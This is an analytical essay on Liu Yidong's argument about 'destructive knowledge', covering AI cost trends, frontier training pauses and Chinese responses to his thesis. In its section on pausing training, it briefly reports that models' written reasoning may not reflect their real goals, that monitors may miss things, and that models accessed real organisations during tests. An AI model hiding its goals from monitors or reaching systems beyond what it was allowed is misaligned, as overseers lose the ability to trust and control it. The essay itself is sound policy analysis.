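The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a better test because it succeeded. Governments agreed that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, industry could make substitutes, and nearly every country joined in phasing the chemicals out. This fits Liu's first three conditions well and shows that the world can meet them. It could do so partly because refrigerators worked with the substitutes, whereas a state that gives up a decisive weapon has no such replacement. Liu's last condition is too vague to be useful, since one can explain any failure afterwards by saying that something else was missing.

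### Liu's evidence

Both sets of accident figures that Liu uses to show a growing danger depend heavily on who recorded the accidents. The dissertation he cites used a World Health Organization database to count technological disasters from 1900 to 2006. The count works out to about 190 a year in roughly the last 30 years of that period and about 6 a year before that. But researchers set up the database only in 1988, so they had to reconstruct most of the century from older records, which were likely to miss smaller accidents in poor countries. World population also roughly quadrupled over the period, and industry and transport grew much more. The thirtyfold increase is therefore hard to interpret. A better test would count only accidents that killed thousands, which newspapers would have reported in any decade.

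Better reporting probably explains even more of the roughly 17-fold rise in reported releases from American biological laboratories between 2004 and 2010. Liu says the number of high-security laboratories grew only two- or threefold over the decade to 2014, so either the average laboratory became several times more careless or staff began reporting incidents they had previously ignored. The second is much more likely, because the federal rules requiring these reports came into force only in 2003. Infections among laboratory workers would be a more reliable measure, since they are harder to overlook.

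Liu's least reliable source is Larry Romanoff, who writes for the website globalresearch.ca. Liu cites his claims that American biological warfare research has concentrated on pathogens that target particular ethnic groups, and that a Pentagon report admitted to about 130 bioweapons research sites. The website is well known for conspiracy theories, and in 2020 Romanoff argued there that COVID-19 had come from the United States. Liu gives no title or date for the Pentagon report. Neither claim should count as evidence without an independent source. Liu also groups these claims with Project BioShield, an American programme that mainly buys vaccines and drugs.

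Liu's argument does not depend on this. The American decision in late 2018 to approve disputed experiments that alter bird flu viruses better supports his concern that defensive research can create new dangers.

### What Liu says about AI

AI plays a fairly small part in the 2020 article. Liu names AI weapons among those that could spread because they need no scarce materials, and he lists strong AI (AI with general abilities like a human's) with synthetic biology and gene editing as fields that should require a licence. Wang reports that Liu also claimed in earlier papers that AI could threaten humanity before it surpasses human intelligence in every respect, produce destructive knowledge itself, and outwit people in strategic contests. By 2024, AI had become central to Liu's argument. In the abstract of that year's paper, he treats the "AI outbreak" and the feeble response to it as evidence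 that the Western model of development is defective. But Chinese companies are in the same race, so competition seems a better explanation than anything specifically Western.

Whether AI fits Liu's definition of destructive knowledge depends on what "AI" refers to. The general methods for training a model are core techniques, and people can use them to build weapons. But translation software and medical imaging also rely on these methods, so counting them all as destructive knowledge would make the category as unmanageable as including all of recombinant DNA technology would. A particular model that can find ways to break into a power grid is a more natural candidate.

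Hagendorff, a German ethicist, made a similar distinction in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019). He applied the term "forbidden knowledge" to methods for building harmful applications as well as to the applications' outputs. He also ranked how available such knowledge is, from an idea through published code and trained models to a finished product. Each step reduces the skill a malicious user needs. One of his examples of high-stakes research was OpenAI's text generator GPT-2, which is far weaker than models anyone can now download. This illustrates how hard it is to decide in advance which research is dangerous.

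Trained models also complicate Liu's claim that knowledge cannot be removed. If a model exists only on a company's own servers, the company can delete it and remove any abilities that nobody else yet knows how to reproduce. Once people have downloaded copies, the loss of tacit skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi described for nuclear weapons offers little protection, because a copy works as well as the original and doesn't depend on skills passed from person to person. Liu also defines destructive knowledge by what *people* can make with it, which does not cover an AI system that causes harm on its own initiative. He addresses that case only in his remarks about robots.

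### Cheaper models and unskilled users

The magic-ring dilemma implies that powerful AI should become cheap and widely available, and it has. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate that the price of a given level of performance may be falling 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. It also cites a study that found the cost of solving problems fell about 24-fold a year on one mathematics test but only about threefold on another.

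Access to capable AI has widened as prices have fallen. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the most advanced models by a year or less. Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may shorten that lag.

Building a new frontier model, by contrast, is extremely expensive. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in 2023. Only a few organisations can afford this, which creates something like the bottleneck that made nuclear controls possible. But controlling frontier development would provide perhaps a year before similar abilities ran on a home computer. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy"), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) warn against copying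 nuclear controls, arguing that the comparison overlooks real differences between the technologies and that a Cold War picture of two rivals ignores everyone else.

Cheap access alone does not make an unskilled person dangerous. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 novices in a real laboratory. The participants averaged between 4 and 5 points on a 30-point scale of experience with skills such as pipetting and cell culture. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is good evidence that practical skill was still a barrier, and counts against the idea that the magic ring already works for biology. The study does not rule out a small effect, or a larger one for people with some training, and the models of late 2026 are much more capable.

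Cyberattacks require no laboratory work. In April 2026 a group of scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell met in London and signed a statement, summarised by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026). They warned that groups with limited technical ability could acquire some state-level means of cyberattack within a year. This forecast is more plausible than the same forecast about biological viruses, because an AI system can carry out most of a cyberattack itself. The magic-ring dilemma therefore probably fits software better than biology, at least for now.

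### Stopping first and correcting later

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are the clearest test of the moving-train dilemma. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company explained that it had slowed development after a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and after early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach a "critical" level of cyberattack ability. It stopped some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that the company had also paused a major frontier training run, and that many other jobs stayed paused until staff moved them to more secure systems.

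In these cases, a leading company in a fierce race stopped first and corrected later, which Liu says people usually cannot do. It also made stopping routine. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that, under the August rules, staff must pause a run immediately if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

The same rules illustrate Liu's worry about less able inspectors, since OpenAI relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning. Fortune notes that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real goals. OpenAI's monitors have an advantage over doping inspectors because they can also examine the model's internal activity while it works, but they may still miss things. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that models had accessed real organisations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models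 Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

The pause in reinforcement learning was also short, and all these measures addressed security faults that OpenAI had every reason to fix. Liu's conditions were easy to meet because a single management could agree on the problem, expected to benefit from solving it and had the authority to act, but they are much harder to meet for the race itself. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) that the apparent international consensus on AI risk conceals a paradox in its governance, even though successive conferences have identified shared dangers. Many of the people involved now agree that the risk is serious, whereas in 2020 Liu thought they did not. But a company that stopped for two years while its rivals continued would probably lose its place at the frontier, and no agreement yet removes that disadvantage.

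## The controls Liu proposes and their reception in China

Liu wants rules that would stop every laboratory in a dangerous field at the same time, because a company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals. His proposals, most of them in the 2020 article, are far stricter than anything governments now apply to civilian research.

### Containing the harm

Liu's slogan is "risk control before innovation" (科技创新、风控先行), whereas investors and governments usually consider a technology's uses first and then try to manage its side effects. He would allow people to develop a technology only if they could contain its harm, however large its benefits. He would therefore prohibit a gene therapy that could cure thousands of patients if nobody could stop others from using the same technique to build a weapon.

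Liu does not say how sure people would have to be that a technology is safe. Very little work in chemistry or biology would pass if developers had to show that nobody could ever misuse it, but almost all of it would pass if they only needed a plausible safety plan.

Liu also wants to control the "total amount" of technological mega-risk. Like a cap on pollution, this would allow some dangerous research as long as the total risk stayed below a limit. A cap is more workable than a veto on each technology, but it requires numbers, which Liu doesn't give. It would also have to fall over time, because even a low constant hazard rate eventually makes disaster certain.

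### Hard ethics

Liu uses the term "hard ethics" (硬伦理) for research rules that would bind everyone in the world, unlike today's voluntary codes and differing national laws. Anyone who wanted to build viruses from scratch, or to work on gene editing or strong AI, would need a licence from a national or international authority. Some research would be forbidden altogether.

Licence holders would have to follow strict rules. Liu's example is a 2007 declaration by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, under which scientists should assess every possible consequence of their work and change or stop it if they find a danger. Scientists who cannot decide alone should suspend the work and alert the public. Anyone who broke the rules would lose their licence and be banned for life from working in the field and from publishing research.

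Every text, photograph or video that reported results from a high-risk field would carry a tracing code showing that its author held a licence. Inspectors, helped or replaced by AI systems, would delete anything without a valid code. The United Nations and other international bodies would create a single worldwide law, so nobody could escape it by crossing a border.

Liu also wants to make ethics part of science. He describes present science as a plane whose two dimensions are phenomena and analysis, and wants to add values as a third. Researchers would then have to treat the question of whether to do an experiment as part of the experiment, instead of leaving it to an outside committee.

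Some of these controls have precedents. The United States already vets individual laboratory workers before they may handle certain pathogens. China punished He Jiankui, who created the first gene-edited babies in 2018, with something close to the lifetime ban Liu proposes. A court sent him to prison for three years, and the health authorities barred him for life from work in assisted reproduction. After his release in 2022 he opened a laboratory in Beijing to work on gene therapy, which the ban did not cover. This gap may be why Liu also wants to stop offenders from publishing.

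The tracing codes could also suppress warnings. If a researcher without a licence discovered that a common laboratory method could make a virus more dangerous, and posted the data online to alert others, inspectors would delete the post under Liu's rules. The rules would need an exception for such researchers, and others would try to use it to publish dangerous results.

### Deadlines and rewards

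Liu thinks people will not agree about these dangers in time. He cites the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth is accepted when its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. Liu says humanity cannot wait that long, so he wants governments to set deadlines and decide without a consensus. He also wants societies to rehearse their errors, since they may not survive learning from real ones.

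Liu's proposal on pay receives less space but is more practical. He argues that good ideas rarely change anything until a group of people profits from them. He says markets reward inventors and investors far beyond what they contribute, while people who protect humanity's long-term safety are paid too little. High enough pay would attract talented people to safety work, and they would then form an interest group strong enough to oppose the existing ones.

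A single government or foundation could immediately start offering higher pay for inspection and defence work. This would not close a dangerous laboratory, but it would produce more of the inspectors and defences that Liu says are missing. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) describes a similar proposal from 2023, when an international group of AI scientists, including Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of China, called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

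### When leaders face a problem

Liu also models when decision-makers face a problem and when they avoid it. A politician can put off a slow-moving problem and leave the consequences to a successor, but the consequences of a fast-moving one arrive too soon to pass on, so facing it is in the politician's own interest as well as the public's. Liu applies this to COVID-19 and to technology in general. He writes that rich people can move away from pollution but cannot buy safety from a technological mega-risk, and that criminals would probably extort money from them first.

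The start of the pandemic only partly fits Liu's model. In early January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the new disease. By the middle of February, the Communist Party had replaced its leaders in both the city and the province. As the model predicts, the consequences reached the officials within weeks, but the prospect of those consequences had not made them face the problem. The model is better as advice to leaders than as a forecast of their behavior.

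It also leaves out the gains from taking a risk. The head of an AI company would die with everyone else in an extinction, but would keep a large share of the profits if the technology succeeded without causing one. Such a person could accept a risk whose dangers far outweigh its benefits for the rest of the world.

### Is it better to be too pessimistic?

Liu defends these severe measures with his asymmetry argument: if the pessimists about technology are wrong, progress is only delayed, but if the optimists are wrong, the result may be irreversible. He says people should slow or pause dangerous research while the dispute continues.

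To weigh this against the lives lost through delay, suppose that a thirty-year pause holds up treatments that would have saved a million people a year. The pause then leads to 30 million deaths, equal to about 0.4 per cent of the 8 billion people now alive. If only people alive today are counted, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Counting future generations makes the threshold much lower.

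These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that Liu is right about the direction of the asymmetry. A small reduction in the risk of extinction can justify a delay with very large downsides. But the pause has to reduce the risk, and most of the benefit is lost if the same dangerous research resumes after thirty years under the same conditions. The argument therefore depends on what people would do with the extra time. It also depends on an estimate of the danger, but Liu claims certainty instead of giving one.

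He also assumes that people can easily undo the pessimists' mistakes. This is true of a short moratorium, but it would be much harder to undo a worldwide authority that can decide who may do research and delete what others publish, because it could silence the people who would show that it was no longer needed.

### Does the plan escape his own objections?

Hard ethics would be as difficult to apply in every laboratory as the ordinary research ethics that Liu rejects. A country that refused to join would attract researchers whom other countries had banned, as Mexico did with the "three-parent" baby. Deleting a published result also fits badly with his premise that knowledge cannot be removed. Deletion might slow the spread of a recipe, but only if inspectors found the recipe before many people had copied it.

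Secret military research is a more serious gap. Weapons laboratories do not publish their most dangerous results, so tracing codes would not expose them. A government that issues licences can also license its own weapons scientists. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, which Russia admitted only in 1992. A worldwide law would need inspectors with the right to enter any military site, and Liu does not say who would send them or what would happen if a nuclear power refused.

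Liu's "law of high-level blinding" would also apply to the inspectors. A licensing body would need experts as good as the applicants, and in a small field these experts might be the applicants' friends or rivals. AI would help in the search for forbidden results, but a system able to recognise a new and dangerous discovery might be the kind of strong AI that Liu wants to restrict.

An international agreement would also take time. A government can decide by a deadline without a consensus, but a treaty binds only the states that accept it. Diplomats spent more than a decade negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though it dealt with weapons that most countries were ready to give up. Liu wants a broader agreement sooner, in a world he describes as badly divided.

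Liu could answer that hard ethics is meant to work only after societies have moved from competition to cooperation, since he says ethics and law depend on a society's model of development. That answer would make his plan more coherent but less useful in an emergency, because a change on that scale would probably take longer than the treaty would.

An imperfect system could still be worth having, as nuclear non-proliferation has been, because licences would stop some careless people. But if partial protection is a reason for hard ethics, it is also a reason for the safeguards that Liu dismisses.

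### How Chinese scholars have responded

Few scholars seem to have discussed Liu's thesis in print, and published criticism is hard to find. This scarcity does not imply that scholars agree with him, since academics often ignore ideas they find unpersuasive.

The clearest support comes from Liu Xiaoting, a philosopher at Beijing Normal University. In *风险本质与发展转型* ("The nature of risks and the transformation of development"), Liu Xiaoting (2020) calls destructive knowledge the most critical source of technological risk and praises Liu Yidong's strategy of putting safety before production. He also wants researchers to replace the "double-edged sword" model of major risks with one that starts from ruin. His article directly follows Liu Yidong's in the same journal issue, and Liu Yidong quotes him approvingly. The two were plainly allies, so his support is weak evidence that the idea has spread.

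Liu Xiaoting turns the thesis into a claim about civilisation as a whole. He borrows the German sociologist Ulrich Beck's idea that modern risk is "reflexive", meaning that people bring it on themselves through their choices. He sees technological risk as the highest form of reflexive risk and treats it together with pollution, global warming and the loss of species. His remedy is mainly moral. He argues that people should want fewer things, develop their inner lives and learn to think as members of one humanity.

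This broader version is harder to test. To show urgency, Liu Xiaoting cites Stephen Hawking's warning that humanity might have only 200 years left on Earth and asks who could refute it. But a physicist's guess isn't evidence just because nobody can disprove it. Liu Xiaoting is more hopeful than Liu Yidong about nuclear weapons. He thinks another conflict like the Second World War has become much less likely and notes that the nuclear powers work together to limit proliferation, whereas Liu Yidong attributes the absence of nuclear war to luck.

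Liu Yidong has also looked to the work of Liu Dachun, a prominent philosopher of science at Renmin University in Beijing, for support. Liu Dachun proposed "reconsideration" (审度) as a third attitude to science, alongside defending it and attacking it. In the abstract of the 2024 article, Liu Yidong writes that bottom-line thinking is for cases where people talk endlessly without agreeing, while reconsideration helps them balance opposing views and decide by consensus.

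The two ideas are hard to reconcile, because weighing both sides tolerantly will often lead to a different answer from starting with the worst case. Liu Yidong's abstract does not explain which should take priority. In *现代科技的伦理反思* ("Ethical reflection on modern technology"), Liu Dachun also relies heavily on the ethical responsibility of scientists, a safeguard that Liu Yidong considers badly flawed. Liu Dachun does agree with him that technology carries values and is not merely a tool.

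Many Chinese scientists have rejected even that much. In *科学不是人* ("Science is not a person"), the Peking University philosopher Liu Huajie (2010) disputed the view, which he described as common among scientists and the public, that science has no values of its own and only its users can be at fault. Zhang Kaixun, one of the writers he answered, disliked the "double-edged sword" metaphor because he thought it blamed the sword instead of the person holding it, which is the opposite of Liu Yidong's objection.

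The Chinese Society for Dialectics of Nature, an association for the philosophy of science and technology, has a committee whose name is very close to Liu's subject, the committee on technological risk governance and human security. In September 2022 the committee held a seminar on the ethical governance of major technological risks. An editor's note in the society's journal, printed above an article by Wang Tianmin and Gao Jianzhu (2022), reports the seminar but does not name the committee's head or mention Liu, so it does not establish that he leads the committee.

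### Chinese policy

The same note links the seminar to the opinions on strengthening the ethical governance of science and technology that the central offices of the Communist Party and the government issued in March 2022. Academic societies quickly organised events in response.

The opinions required "ethics first", a slogan Liu had used in 2020, but the phrase is too general to show Liu's influence. Wang and Gao's article *科技异化新态势下伦理治理的新精神* ("The new spirit of ethical governance under the new situation of technological alienation") likewise lists forbidden zones in research among the measures scholars had proposed, but does not cite Liu.

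The ethics-review rules that followed in 2023 are much milder than Liu's plan. Institutions that do sensitive research in medicine, the life sciences or AI must set up review committees, and outside experts must do a second review of a short list of riskier projects. The rules mostly provide for reviews of projects, by committees that the institutions themselves appoint, whereas Liu wants an outside authority to license individuals.

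Chinese AI rules partly overlap with Liu's concerns. Wasil and Durgin quote 2024 security requirements that providers of generative AI be cautious about models able to deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. The same document also contains ordinary political censorship. It lists content that violates "core socialist values" as a main risk and requires providers to suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day.

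China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 comes closer to his international proposals. It supports risk-based testing and discussions at the United Nations about an institution to govern AI. But it also calls for countries to share AI technology under open-source terms, which for a dangerous model would be the kind of irreversible release that Liu wants to prevent.

### The "Western" model and China's part in the race

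Liu calls modern science Western science and traces its faults to the market economy that developed with the Industrial Revolution. He objects to the rush to be first and to make a profit, and to the fact that a discoverer can win a great prize even if the discovery later leads to disaster. He cites Silicon Valley's habit of building first and asking forgiveness later. He hopes China can offer a better way through its tradition of harmony and its official idea of a "community with a shared future for mankind".

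Liu Yidong's criticism of commercial incentives is persuasive, but the label "Western" is not. The Soviet Union had no market economy and still built enormous nuclear and biological arsenals. Military rivalry, which Liu Yidong's account of competition covers well, explains this better. Liu Xiaoting attributes technological risk mainly to profit-seeking capital and centralised political power. This explanation fits the Soviet case and does not exempt any country in advance.

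China competes as well. In *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* ("Technological breakthroughs and reflections on risk in the age of AI"), the Fudan University philosopher Wang Xingfu (2025) writes that the Chinese company DeepSeek's forceful entry into a field the United States had dominated set off global competition and made AI a key geopolitical bargaining chip. *科技安全风险监测预警体系构建研究*, in which Liu Xiaofeng and colleagues (2024) plan an early-warning system, treats "technology security" as part of China's national security. The risks it lists include misuse, foreign rivalry, dependence on foreign technology and problems in developing talent. Liu Yidong wants governments to replace this national viewpoint with that of humanity.

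His own recommendations show the same conflict. In the 2024 abstract he calls for a "world science centre" to be built faster, a phrase that in Chinese policy usually refers to China's ambition to become one. A country could try to lead science to make it safer, but American AI companies give much the same reason for trying to stay ahead.

Other Chinese scholars are less inclined to treat the West as the problem. Wang Shuo, Wen Kanxiao and Li Zhengfeng (2024), in *中国式现代化视域下科技伦理治理的问题意识*, recommend learning from how developed countries govern research ethics. They also want to control "ethics dumping", in which researchers move work to places with weaker rules.

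Politics may affect how Liu divides the blame. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three leading researchers, notes that Chinese experts generally avoid publicly contradicting the Party but have considerable freedom where it has not settled its position. Criticising Western capitalism is safe for a Chinese academic, so Liu's criticism of it is weak evidence of what he thinks of Chinese laboratories. His statement that humanity should have no nuclear weapons does, however, imply that China should have none.

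### Other Chinese warnings about AI

The Chinese figures best known abroad for warning about extreme risks from AI are mostly AI researchers, and Liu is not among them. Zeng Yi, who works at the same academy as Liu, has asked why a superintelligence should treat people kindly when people do not treat other forms of life that way. China nominated him to the expert panel of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Wasil and Durgin describe the Chinese scholars who raise existential risks as an influential minority, but they sought out statements acknowledging extreme dangers, so their paper cannot show how common such views are.

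Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University made the remark closest to Liu's thesis when he compared AI to nuclear technology and said that it might have been best never to discover uranium and radium. But Zhang has mostly worked for international cooperation on safety and has not asked for a general halt to dangerous knowledge. According to Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, he was one of the four scientists who started the dialogue series that held its fifth meeting in London in 2026.

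Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, which he pictures as a line at 45 degrees. Liu would want safety to come first. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest models. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he said in 2025 that the right response to a sharp spear was to build a stronger shield, not to blunt the spear. Liu thinks nobody will ever build a defence against some dangerous technologies.
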